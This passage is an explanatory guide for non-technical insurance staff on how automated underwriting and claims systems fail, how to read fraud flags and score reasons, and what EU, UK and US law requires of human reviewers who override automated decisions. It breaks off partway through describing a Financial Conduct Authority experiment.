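# AI literacy for non-technical staff: recognising failure signals and overriding automated decisions

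## How automated decisions reach an underwriter or claims manager

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill a person needs to use an AI system sensibly, including knowing how it can fail. In an insurance company, most of the people who need it are underwriters, who decide whether to insure an applicant and on what terms, and claims managers, who decide whether to pay for a loss and how much. Both now receive scores, recommendations and draft texts from systems they did not build and usually cannot inspect, and their employers expect them to catch the outputs that are wrong. A reviewer here is an employee who sees an automated output before or after it takes effect and may change it. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the output.

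Reviewers benefit from knowing which kind of system produced a result, because each kind fails differently. A fixed rule can produce a wrong answer when someone enters the wrong date. A scoring model gets a fairly steady share of cases wrong even when it works as intended. A language model, which generates text, can write a fluent sentence that nothing in the file supports.

### A motor claim

In a hypothetical but ordinary claim, another car runs into the back of a driver's hatchback at a junction. That evening the driver fills in the insurer's online form, writes four sentences about the accident and uploads six photographs.

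An automated system first applies fixed rules written by someone at the insurer. For example, a rule may stop a claim if the policy was not in force on the day of the accident, or send it to a person if the driver's name is not on the policy. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as efficient and repeatable but prone to fail in situations they were not programmed for.

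A scoring model then gives the claim a number between 0 and 1, the estimated chance of fraud, based on fields such as the age of the policy, the number of earlier claims and the delay before the driver reported the accident. The hatchback claim scores 0.12. The insurer's threshold is 0.60, at or above which the system flags a claim for investigation, so it doesn't flag this one.

Meanwhile, an image model matches the damage visible in the photographs to patterns from earlier repairs and estimates £1,450 for a rear bumper and one lamp. Insurers can automate claims steps such as checks on images and invoices to pay customers sooner, according to the *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates insurance supervision in the European Union. However, the estimate can only cover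 damage visible in the photographs, which do not show the metal behind the bumper.

A language model then summarises the form, the transcript of a phone call and the repairer's emails in one paragraph for the claims handler. The last system is an agent, a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out several steps towards a goal. It might ask the driver for a missing document, book the repair and draft the settlement letter. Richardson and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent interprets the goal, plans smaller tasks, uses outside tools, checks the intermediate results, and stops when the goal is met or the uncertainty is too great. They also warn against reading much into the word "agentic", which in their own system means an orderly sequence of defined steps with no independent authority.

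If every figure stays within the insurer's limits, the insurer pays the claim without anyone reading the file. But suppose the repairer removes the bumper, finds a bent frame and sends an invoice for £3,900. A rule refers any invoice that far above the estimate to a claims manager. The manager opens a file containing a reason for referral, a low fraud score, an outdated estimate, a summary written before the invoice arrived, and a draft letter offering the old amount. None of the systems has malfunctioned, but the estimate, the summary and the letter would each mislead a manager who took them as current.

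### A life insurance application

A 46-year-old applies for £400,000 of life cover over twenty years and answers "yes" to a question about high blood pressure. A fixed rule requires a doctor's report for that answer at that sum. An agent requests the report and sends the surgery a reminder. When the thirty-page report arrives, a language model extracts the readings, diagnoses and prescriptions and drafts a summary. EIOPA (2026) lists underwriting assistants and data extraction from medical reports among the internal tools that European insurers described to it.

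The extracted readings go into a scoring model, which estimates the applicant's risk of death relative to others of the same age and recommends a premium 50% above the standard rate. An underwriter then accepts the recommendation, changes it, asks for more evidence or declines the application.

This chain has two weak points that the motor claim did not have. If the language model picks up a blood pressure reading from the wrong year, the scoring model will process it like any other number, and the result will look normal. The applicant may also have told an adviser by telephone that the worst reading dates from the week of a parent's funeral. This is soft information, a relevant fact that the model never received, and the underwriter may be the only party to the decision who has it.

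### Who decides

The same scoring model can have very different consequences depending on what the insurer lets it do. There are three common arrangements.

- **The system decides alone.** It pays, prices, accepts or declines, and a person looks at the case only if the customer complains or an auditor selects it.
- **The system recommends and a person decides.** Every case passes a reviewer, as in the life application above.
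- **The system refers unusual cases.** It settles the ordinary ones by itself and sends the remainder to a person, as in the motor claim. The industry's name for the part that no person touches is straight-through processing.

A claims manager who sees only referred claims cannot judge from daily experience how good the system is, because the claims it wrongly paid or refused without referral never reach them. Referral also depends on the system identifying the cases it should not settle, which is difficult.

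Richardson and colleagues tested automated underwriting on 635 invented applications for small-business insurance, covering 127 types of business, with an invented 143-page guidebook of underwriting rules. A typical difficult case was a shop that leases 12,000 square feet and sells groceries in the front half, where the guidebook allows groceries only below 5,000 square feet. The rule is easy to apply once the grocery area has been worked out as 6,000 square feet. In 127 of the applications, the decisive fact was missing and the only right answer was to refer the application. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, used on its own, did so in 57% of these applications. Giving it relevant passages from the guidebook did not help (54%). An agent with separate steps for finding missing facts and checking the logic reached 84%, but it still accepted or rejected about 20 of these applications without enough evidence.

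The percentages will not carry over to any particular insurer, because newer models may well do better and real applications are messier than invented ones. Even so, a short referral queue is weak evidence that there were few hard cases. Richardson and colleagues call the threshold for referral a policy choice. An insurer weighs the cost of a wrong acceptance against wrong rejections, staff time and customer delay, and another insurer with the same software could reasonably refer twice as many cases.

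### How far insurers use each arrangement

Surveys report how many insurers use AI far more often than they report whether a person or the system makes the decision. The best recent source on generative AI, which includes language models, is EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), which covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds were using the technology, though most had not got past a proof of concept. *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a summary of the results by the law firm DLA Piper, adds that systems which support human decisions are common, and that only 84 of the 957 reported uses were agents, mostly at an early stage. Mitton and Smith's *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (2026), which draws on the same results, found limited appetite for letting agents act by themselves.

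According to EIOPA's 2025 impact assessment, which cites a May 2024 report, 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers had adopted some form of AI. EIOPA adds that insurers most often use AI with human oversight and that some systems are highly automated, but it gives no figures for either group. *AI for better insurance* (Bratanova, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) rated recent adoption in Australia as "medium to high" in claims triage, fraud detection and underwriting. Those ratings came from workshops with an industry working group, and the country's insurance trade association commissioned the work, so they are better read as informed opinion than as measurement.

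British figures are more recent but less specific. According to Insurance Business' *Majority of UK insurers now running AI in core functions*, 55% of UK insurers say they have integrated AI into some business functions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth in a series of surveys run with the Financial Conduct Authority. Its headline figure was 86% adoption across the whole financial sector, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

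The most recent breakdown by degree of automation is in the previous survey round, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). It found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions itself but was designed to have humans oversee critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. These figures are two years old and cover banks as well as insurers. They also count uses rather than decisions, and a single autonomous use can settle a very large number of claims, so that 2% could account for a much larger share of decisions.

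AI therefore probably reaches underwriters and claims managers today mainly as a recommendation or a referral. It is unclear from the published figures how many cases never reach a person, so a reviewer would have to ask the employer.

### How a scoring model learns

Before language models arrived, most of the AI that European insurers used was supervised machine learning, which EIOPA describes as training an algorithm on labelled data. Suppose an insurer has 200,000 closed motor claims. Each is a row in a table, with the facts of the claim in the columns and the outcome, "fraud" or "not fraud", in the last one. The software starts with arbitrary weights for the facts, calculates a score for every row, compares the scores with the recorded outcomes and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the scores stop improving. The developers leave some rows out of the training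 and use them afterwards to check that the model also works on other claims.

The trained model is a set of statistical regularities. If 40 in every 1,000 claims from the first month of a policy are labelled as fraud, compared with 15 in every 1,000 later claims, an early claim will tend to raise the fraud score. The model contains no explanation for the difference, and an honest customer who has an accident in the second week gets the higher score too.

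The image model in the motor claim was trained in much the same way, on photographs paired with past repair bills. Its estimate is therefore a prediction based on what repairers charged for damage that looked similar.

Every model of this type predicts the past decisions it was trained on, and this is probably the most useful single thing for a reviewer to know. In the table, a claim is labelled as fraud if somebody thought it worth investigating and an investigator concluded that the customer had lied, whether or not that was true. Fraud that nobody noticed is labelled "not fraud", so training pushes the model to give similar claims a low score. If investigators used to look harder at claims from certain postcodes, they will have found more fraud there, and the model will reproduce the pattern. Bratanova and colleagues point out that a system trained on historical fraud may miss new kinds,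 including fraud that people commit with the help of AI.

An underwriting model trained on past acceptances and refusals will imitate the underwriters who made them, including their mistakes. The insurer can instead train the model on actual deaths or losses, which measure risk more directly. But it only has this data for people it agreed to insure, and in life insurance the data takes decades to accumulate.

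### What a flag means

A score leads to action only when somebody sets a threshold above which the model flags a claim. Any threshold will produce both false positives (honest claims that the model flags) and false negatives (fraudulent claims that it lets through). Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest customers.

These errors add up in unintuitive ways. For example, an insurer might receive 10,000 claims, 2% of them fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

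| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 650 flagged claims, 160 are fraudulent. That is about 25%. The model has a good detection rate and a low false alarm rate, and three out of four of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. The reason is that honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so that 5% of the honest group is a much bigger number than 80% of the fraudulent group. As a formula:

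share of flagged claims that are fraudulent = (0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25

A manager who reads "flagged" as "fraud" will therefore be wrong about 490 customers in every 10,000 claims. Bratanova and colleagues mention the anxiety and delay that extra verification can cause genuine customers, and the risk of wrongly rejected claims. The flag raises the chance of fraud from 2% to 25%, which is good reason to look at a claim more closely but far from enough to refuse it. Before becoming more confident that a claim is fraudulent, the manager should look for evidence that the model did not have, for example by calling the repairer. The fact that the policy is only two weeks old adds little if the model already used the policy's age to raise the score.

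The absence of a flag needs the same care. Forty fraudulent claims went through unflagged, about one in every 234 of the unflagged ones.

The 25% figure depends on how common fraud is among the claims. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same model, still catching 80% of fraud and wrongly flagging 5% of legitimate claims, would be correct in 64% of its flags. A reviewer who moves from one line of business to another can therefore see the same red marker when the odds of fraud are quite different. An overall accuracy figure is not much help either. The model in the table is right about 9,470 claims out of 10,000, or 94.7%, but a model that never flagged anything would be right about 98% and catch no fraud at all. It is more useful to ask whoever runs the system how many of the last hundred flagged claims turned out to be fraudulent, and how anyone established that.

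### Two opposite errors

A reviewer can trust such a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it, or to miss problems the system did not flag. For example, a claims manager might refuse a flagged claim even though the repairer's photographs support the customer's account, or approve an unflagged claim with an obviously altered invoice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

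The fraud example shows how a sensible person could develop algorithm aversion. Someone who opens five flagged claims at random has about a one in four chance of finding that all five are honest. After that, they might naturally conclude that the tool is useless and start clearing flags unread, even though it is performing exactly as its developers said it would. Urging staff to be more sceptical may reduce automation bias but make algorithm aversion worse. The manager needs a roughly correct expectation of how often the system is wrong, and on which cases.

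### A wrong picture of the system

Staff who have no such expectation tend to form their own. In an early example, *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations* (Benk, Weibel and Ferrario, 2022) reports on video interviews with 14 employees of a Swiss insurer. Nine built models or prepared data for them. The other five, four case handlers and a case manager, used a system that classified claims from written descriptions of the loss, for instance as household or car damage. The researchers watched these five at work and then asked them about the tool.

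The system used machine learning on the free text, but four of the five believed that it matched keywords, and some had changed how they wrote to suit it. One put the keyword before the description, believing this helped. Another had concluded that the system became confused "when one writes too much". Others did not tailor their writing to the classifier and typed as much as they could, to help the colleagues who would handle the claim later.

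The study covered only five people at one company, so it cannot show how common such beliefs are, and it did not measure whether the altered wording made the classifications worse. But a handler who trims a description to suit an imagined keyword search may remove details that the classifier or a colleague could have used. Benk and colleagues point out that the altered text may also become training data for later versions of the system. They also note that highlighting the words that influenced a classification, a common way of explaining such systems, could have strengthened the staff's belief in keywords instead of correcting it.

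The five said they trusted the claims process more than the AI. One did not trust the system at all but trusted colleagues to finish the case correctly. Another thought a wrong output was no problem, "as the claim managers will adjust it".

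## What the law requires of staff and of human review

Insurers in the European Union have had a legal duty to deal with misunderstandings of this kind since 2 February 2025, when the first parts of the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, began to apply. The duty is fairly light and covers all AI systems. Stricter rules will start in December 2027, but will cover only a few of the systems insurers use. Data protection law adds a test of whether a person actually made a decision or merely signed it. In the United States, most of the specific rules come from individual states and concern health insurance.

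### The duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the *EU AI Act* applies both to companies that develop AI systems and to companies that use them at work. The original text required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and other people who operate the systems on their behalf. For an insurer, those other people could include staff at an outside firm that handles claims.

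The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced this wording on 27 July 2026. Employers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. They must still consider what their staff already know, the context in which staff will use the system, and the people they will use it on.

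A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the resulting duty as an obligation of means, which means the employer must make a suitable effort but does not have to guarantee an outcome. An employer that does nothing is still in breach.

The Parliament and the Council explained in the preamble that companies had told them a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and that data indicated it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. They also argued that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law threatens penalties. This last argument seems weak, since it would apply equally well to most safety training. The argument about small firms is better, because a broker with six employees and a chatbot does not need the same programme as a life insurer. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed the change as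 pragmatic and stressed that the duty had survived, but KI-Campus is a German platform that provides AI courses, so it has an interest in the duty remaining.

The argument against the new wording is that it shifts attention from what staff know to what the employer did. Suppose an insurer runs one short online course, and most of its claims handlers still believe afterwards that the classifier matches keywords. A supervisor could have objected under the old wording that the handlers didn't know enough, but the insurer can now cite the course in its defence.

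However, the old duty was weaker in practice than it sounds. The European Commission had already explained in its *AI literacy questions and answers* that employers did not have to measure their employees' knowledge. The duty was also replaced before anyone could enforce it. According to Burges Salmon's *AI literacy European Commission publishes FAQ*, national authorities were to supervise and enforce Article 4 from 3 August 2026, one week after the softer version took effect. The practical loss is therefore probably small, but staff who want better training can no longer argue that the law entitles them to a sufficient level of training.

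The Commission must also publish practical examples of compliance, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives. The examples and objectives may eventually define the duty in more detail than its wording does.

### Which insurance systems are high-risk

The Act places much heavier duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. In insurance, these are systems that assess individual people's risk or set their premiums for life and health cover. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explains how the Commission interprets this category.

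The model in the life insurance application above would fall within this category, because the insurer uses its estimate in deciding whether to offer cover and on what terms. It would remain there even if an underwriter signed every decision, because the Commission includes systems intended to provide information for a potential decision about access to a policy.

The draft also includes accident and sickness cover, private long-term care insurance, personal pensions and credit life insurance, which pays off a loan if the borrower dies. It leaves out motor and home insurance and insurance-based investment products.

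Claims systems are not covered, even in health insurance. The Commission reasons that checking whether a claim is valid, or calculating the payout, differs from assessing risk or setting a price, though it accepts that the outcome may affect a customer's enjoyment of the insurance. The boundary could be hard to apply. A health claims system that also recommended cancelling policies because customers had concealed an illness would arguably be assessing risk, since the same draft treats revoking a policy as part of access to insurance.

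Fraud detection is also exempt, but only as a separate system. If a life insurer buys one product that both prices applications and looks for fraud, the fraud feature does not exempt the product.

Some tools used in high-risk decisions can be exempt from the stricter rules. *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists exceptions for narrow procedural tasks and for tasks that only prepare an assessment. A supplier might use the second exception for a language model that summarises a doctor's report. The underwriter would then receive a score covered by the strict rules and a summary covered by lighter ones, even though a blood pressure reading from the wrong year would enter the file through the summary. Systems that profile people cannot use the exceptions, and a supplier that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before selling the product.

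All of this is provisional, as the draft dates from May 2026. The European Commission notes in its companion document, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended law, contains the Act's rule on human oversight. Whoever supplies a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can do five things:

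- **Understand its capacities and limits**, and monitor it well enough to notice unexpected results.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act uses this term, and it singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for a person's decision.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** A recommended premium 50% above the standard rate is a statistical estimate about people with similar records, and the underwriter should not read it as a medical finding.
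- **Disregard, override or reverse the output**, or decide not to use the system at all, in any particular situation.
- **Stop the system** safely, with a button or a similar procedure. In underwriting, this would probably mean taking the model out of use and passing new applications to underwriters.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives suppliers considerable discretion. Article 14 does not require anyone to look at every case. It requires a second person to confirm the result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, so an insurer can leave oversight of a pricing model to one underwriter. A supplier only has to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and a warning on the screen might be enough, even if it doesn't change anyone's decisions.

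### What the employer must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the insurer's own duties. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. The 2026 amendment did not change this requirement. An underwriter who has attended a course but still cannot interpret the score would therefore be the wrong person to oversee a high-risk system under Article 26, even though this may not be a problem under Article 4.

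The word "authority" matters as much as "competence". An underwriter who can recommend a change, but whose manager must approve every departure from the model, does not clearly have the authority to override it. The Act lets insurers organise their own staff, so sending difficult overrides to a senior colleague could still comply, as long as someone in the chain can change the result.

The Commission's text also contains several duties that depend on what reviewers notice and report:

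- The insurer must follow the supplier's instructions and make sure that the data it enters is relevant and sufficiently representative.
- It must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use.
- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
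- It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

A financial institution, such as an insurer, that follows the governance rules in financial services law is deemed to have met the general monitoring duty, and it keeps the logs with the records that those rules already require. It must still meet the requirements for choosing overseers.

An insurer that develops its own pricing model and puts it into service under its own name has the duties of both supplier and user, because the Act treats it as both.

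### When the stricter rules start

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026. The Parliament and the Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for life and health insurance systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Many existing systems may remain exempt for longer. The rules will cover a system already in use before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A life insurer could introduce a pricing model in November 2027 and run it for years without having any duties to its underwriters under Article 26. It is less clear what happens if the insurer retrains the model every year on new data but changes nothing else. To work out which rules apply, an underwriter needs to know when the system first went into service and what has changed since.

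### Motor, home and claims

The AI Act gives the claims manager in the motor example little beyond Article 4, but general insurance law fills part of the gap. EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (August 2025) explains to national supervisors how existing insurance legislation applies to AI. It focuses on systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classifies as high-risk, so it covers motor pricing, home underwriting and most claims tools.

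EIOPA's framework covers human oversight, alongside data governance, record-keeping, fairness, cyber security and explainability. For oversight, it expects an insurer to decide who is responsible for what, from the board to the staff who work with the system, and to train those people for their roles. How much an insurer must do depends on the risk. A model that refuses claims would justify more oversight than one that sorts incoming post.

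The Opinion creates no new rights for staff or customers, and a claims manager cannot enforce it. It influences insurers through the supervisor, who can ask them to show how their oversight works. EIOPA plans further guidance on particular systems.

### When a signed decision is still automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to all lines of insurance and to simple fixed rules, which may not count as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing life cover or a large motor claim would normally have such an effect.

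A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For health data, which life underwriters use constantly, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

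European data protection authorities say in their guidelines on automated decision-making, revised in 2018, that a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A person who routinely applies automated results without any actual influence on them does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. On this view, if an insurer's claims manager confirms 200 recommended refusals in a morning without opening a file, the refusals are still automated decisions.

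In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA had not formally decided anything and the lender could not explain the score.

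An insurer that buys fraud scores from a vendor is in a similar position. The judgment does not set a limit on how much reliance is too much. Override rates would be relevant but ambiguous, because if underwriters accept 99% of a model's recommendations, they may be signing without reading, or the model may be good. The insurer would need to show what the underwriters looked at. The judgment also applies less clearly where one company both calculates the score and makes the decision, although the regulators' rule against token involvement still applies.

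Meaningful review, in the legal sense, therefore requires authority, competence and information. Neither the regulators' test nor Article 26 mentions time, but meaningful review must require it too, because nobody can consider all the relevant data in a thirty-page medical report in one minute.

The July 2026 regulation did not amend Article 22. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would rewrite the article as a list of situations in which companies may make solely automated decisions. It would also establish that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Anyone relying on the exact wording should check whether the proposal has become law.

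### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, a company must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

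The new law is more permissive about automation itself. Outside sensitive categories such as health data, a company may generally automate a significant decision if it provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. A British motor insurer therefore has more freedom than a French one to refuse a claim automatically, but a life insurer that uses medical records still faces tight limits.

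The Act lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful involvement. In its earlier guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, expected reviewers to check recommendations actively, to have real influence on the outcome, including the authority and competence to go against the system, and to weigh factors beyond the data the system used. The last point concerns soft information, such as the life applicant's explanation of the worst reading, which a reviewer confined to the model's inputs could not consider.

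Some British reviewers will also need to know the EU rules. The AI Act covers companies outside the Union if people use the system's output inside it, according to Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. A London life insurer that scores applicants in Dublin could therefore have the same duty as an Irish insurer to ensure its underwriters have the necessary competence, training and authority.

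### The United States

In the United States, insurance regulation is mainly a state responsibility. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators work together, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, and more than twenty states have since issued it in some form. The bulletin states that decisions made with AI must comply with existing law, including the laws on unfair claims practices, and that insurers should have a written programme for governing AI. They should match their controls to factors including the possible harm to consumers and the extent of human involvement in the final decision. But the bulletin does not require a person to make any particular decision.

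Several states impose such a requirement in health insurance, mostly when insurers refuse care as medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, was an influential early example. It allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to decide that care is not medically necessary. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Insurers may use AI in the review, but the tool must use the patient's own clinical history and circumstances and cannot rely only on group data.

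Laws that other states passed in 2025 differ in ways that matter to a reviewer:

- Nebraska's LB 77 prohibits an insurer's reviewers from using AI as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary.
- Texas's SB 815 goes further and prohibits them from using an automated system to make such a denial even in part, although they may use one for administrative support.
- Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review each denial individually and to exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.
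- Maryland's HB 820 follows California in requiring attention to the individual patient and in prohibiting an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care.

A doctor who glances at an AI recommendation and agrees with it might satisfy a rule against using AI as the "sole basis" for a decision, but it would be much harder to call that independent medical judgment. Arizona's wording is closest to the European idea of meaningful review because it covers what the reviewer does as well as who the reviewer is.

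None of these laws helps a motor or home claims manager. In 2025, Florida legislators tried to go further with SB 794, which would have required a qualified human professional to make any decision to deny all or part of an insurance claim, including property and casualty claims. The bill did not pass that year, and sponsors brought a similar one for the 2026 session. Staff who handle Florida claims should check whether any version has become law. Elsewhere, motor and home insurers are still subject to the ordinary rules on unfair claims practices, which commonly forbid refusing a claim without a reasonable investigation. A fraud score alone would be a poor substitute for that investigation.

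| Decision | Place | What the reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or pricing an individual for life or health cover with a high-risk system | EU, from 2 December 2027, with an exception for older systems | Understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system |
| Refusing a motor, home or health claim | EU | Change the outcome after considering all the relevant data; otherwise the decision may count as solely automated |
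| Any decision with a significant effect on a customer | UK | Have a meaningful part in the decision; if it is fully automated, reconsider it when the customer asks |
| Denying care as medically unnecessary | California | Judge the individual clinical case as a licensed and competent professional |
| Denying care as medically unnecessary | Arizona | Review the case individually and exercise independent medical judgment |
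| Refusing a motor or home claim | Most US states | No AI-specific test for the reviewer; the insurer must investigate reasonably |

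## Signs that a score or recommendation is wrong

Reviewers with the authority to change a decision still need to recognise which outputs are wrong. A failure signal is something a reviewer can observe that makes an error more likely. It is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove the output is wrong. Reviewers can do most of the useful checks without technical knowledge, by comparing the output with the file. The evidence on these signals comes mainly from lending and child welfare, and the insurance examples here are invented.

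Staff can make five checks on a single case, and it makes sense to do them in order. If the accident date is wrong, for example, studying the reasons for the score is pointless until someone has corrected the date and rerun the model.

### Wrong or outdated inputs

The reviewer should start by checking that the facts behind the score are true and current. Suppose a driver has an accident on 3 April and reports it two days later. The driver types the accident date as 03/04, and software set up for American dates stores it as 4 March. The fraud model receives a reporting delay of 32 days instead of two, and the claim scores 0.66, above the insurer's threshold of 0.60. The score is useless because the date is wrong, even though the model has worked as intended. A reviewer can find the fault in half a minute by comparing the recorded delay with the form.

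Zeros are also suspicious, because some software stores a missing value as zero. If a customer of twelve years is listed with "0 months of previous cover", a database query probably failed.

An input can also be accurate but misleading. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025), a study of American car loans, gives two examples. A bankruptcy can lower a credit score for seven to ten years, even if the borrower's finances recovered long ago. During the COVID-19 pandemic, payment relief and government support temporarily inflated scores.

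Staff rarely have time to verify every input, so it makes sense to start with those that affected the score most, if the system lists them, and then check anything that a person typed by hand or a language model extracted from a document.

### Missing facts

Next, the reviewer should ask whether the file or the customer can supply something important that the model never received. For example, a home insurance model might give a high fraud score to a customer with three water damage claims in five years. If the first two leaks came from the flat upstairs, the claims are weaker evidence of fraud, but the model has no field for where a leak started. Reviewers can only notice this gap if they know which fields the model uses, so a list from the team that runs it is useful.

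Evidence from lending suggests that soft information is a large part of what people add to AI recommendations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed the records of a small-business lender whose loan officers made the final decision after an AI recommendation. The more soft information the officers collected and used, the more they added to profits beyond what the recommendations alone would have achieved. They added less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms. Officers who collect more soft information may also be better at their jobs in other ways, so the information may not explain the whole difference.

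A customer's written explanation may be less informative than it used to be, because many people now write with the help of a language model. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, the research page of Tian Lu of Arizona State University, describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 small-loan applications. The researchers varied the share of applicants who used a language model from 0% to 75%. When 15–30% used one, outcomes for qualified borrowers improved without any effect on defaults. When 60–75% did, the applications became so alike that the evaluators made less effort and worse decisions. A claims manager may therefore learn more about what happened from a telephone call than from a written account.

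### Reasons that do not fit

Many scoring systems show reasons with the score. A reason code is a short standard phrase for a factor that raised or lowered the score, such as "policy under 30 days old". A feature-importance chart shows similar information as bars, one for each input, or "feature". For a claim that scores 0.71, the chart might start from an average score of 0.09 and add 0.30 for the new policy, 0.20 for the late report and 0.12 for earlier claims.

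These figures describe how the model reached 0.71. They do not show that the inputs are correct, and a wrong reporting delay would still produce a long bar. They also do not show that a factor caused anything, since a new policy does not make a driver lie. Removing a factor may not lower the score by the length of its bar, because many models combine inputs in complicated ways. Some charts describe the model's behaviour across all cases and may not apply to the claim on the screen, so a reviewer should ask which type of chart the system displays.

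The reviewer should compare the reasons with the file and with each other. The reason "late report" conflicts with a file showing that the driver phoned from the roadside. In a life application, "no treatment for high blood pressure" and "repeat prescription for blood pressure tablets" cannot both be true, and the software most likely misread the doctor's report. But it is normal for some reasons to count in the applicant's favour and others against, such as "non-smoker" and "high blood pressure".

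Contradictory reasons were a useful signal in a field experiment on lending. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, asked human evaluators to decide on loan applications alone, then make a final decision after receiving an algorithm's recommendation. Across four conditions, the evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant and either could or could not see the algorithm's reasons. The final decisions, both approvals and refusals, were better than those made by the evaluators alone or the algorithm alone.

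Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate. The gains came from relatively few cases where it was wrong and an evaluator corrected it. Evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons chose their overrides better, though they did not disagree much more often. They were significantly more likely to disagree when the reasons appeared inconsistent, and those disagreements were much more likely to improve the decision. The main benefit was fewer wrong refusals, without a significant increase in risky approvals.

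Wang and colleagues found that general differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement without improving the joint decisions. Lu added that too much disagreement made decisions worse. "I would have scored this lower" is therefore a poor failure signal by itself. A specific contradiction that a colleague could also see is a better one.

Seeing the reasons increased the joint gain when evaluators had rich information about the applicant but reduced it when they had little. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a similar result from another experiment, which was run with a microlending platform in China, according to *Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025). Evaluators had fewer defaults than the algorithm alone when they had both extensive information and the algorithm's explanations, but not when they had only one of these. This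 seems plausible, because a reviewer needs something to check the reasons against. But the experiments share two authors and both concern lending, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

### How explanations can mislead

An experiment by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, gives more reason for caution. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested 8,860 UK adults, who were consumers rather than trained staff. Each judged five invented credit decisions and earned money for correct answers.

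Two of the decisions were right, and three wrongly refused the applicant. In one refusal, the algorithm used a debt collection record that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In another, it relied entirely on a debt collection record and ignored favourable facts such as an income of £180,000. In the third, it did not consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

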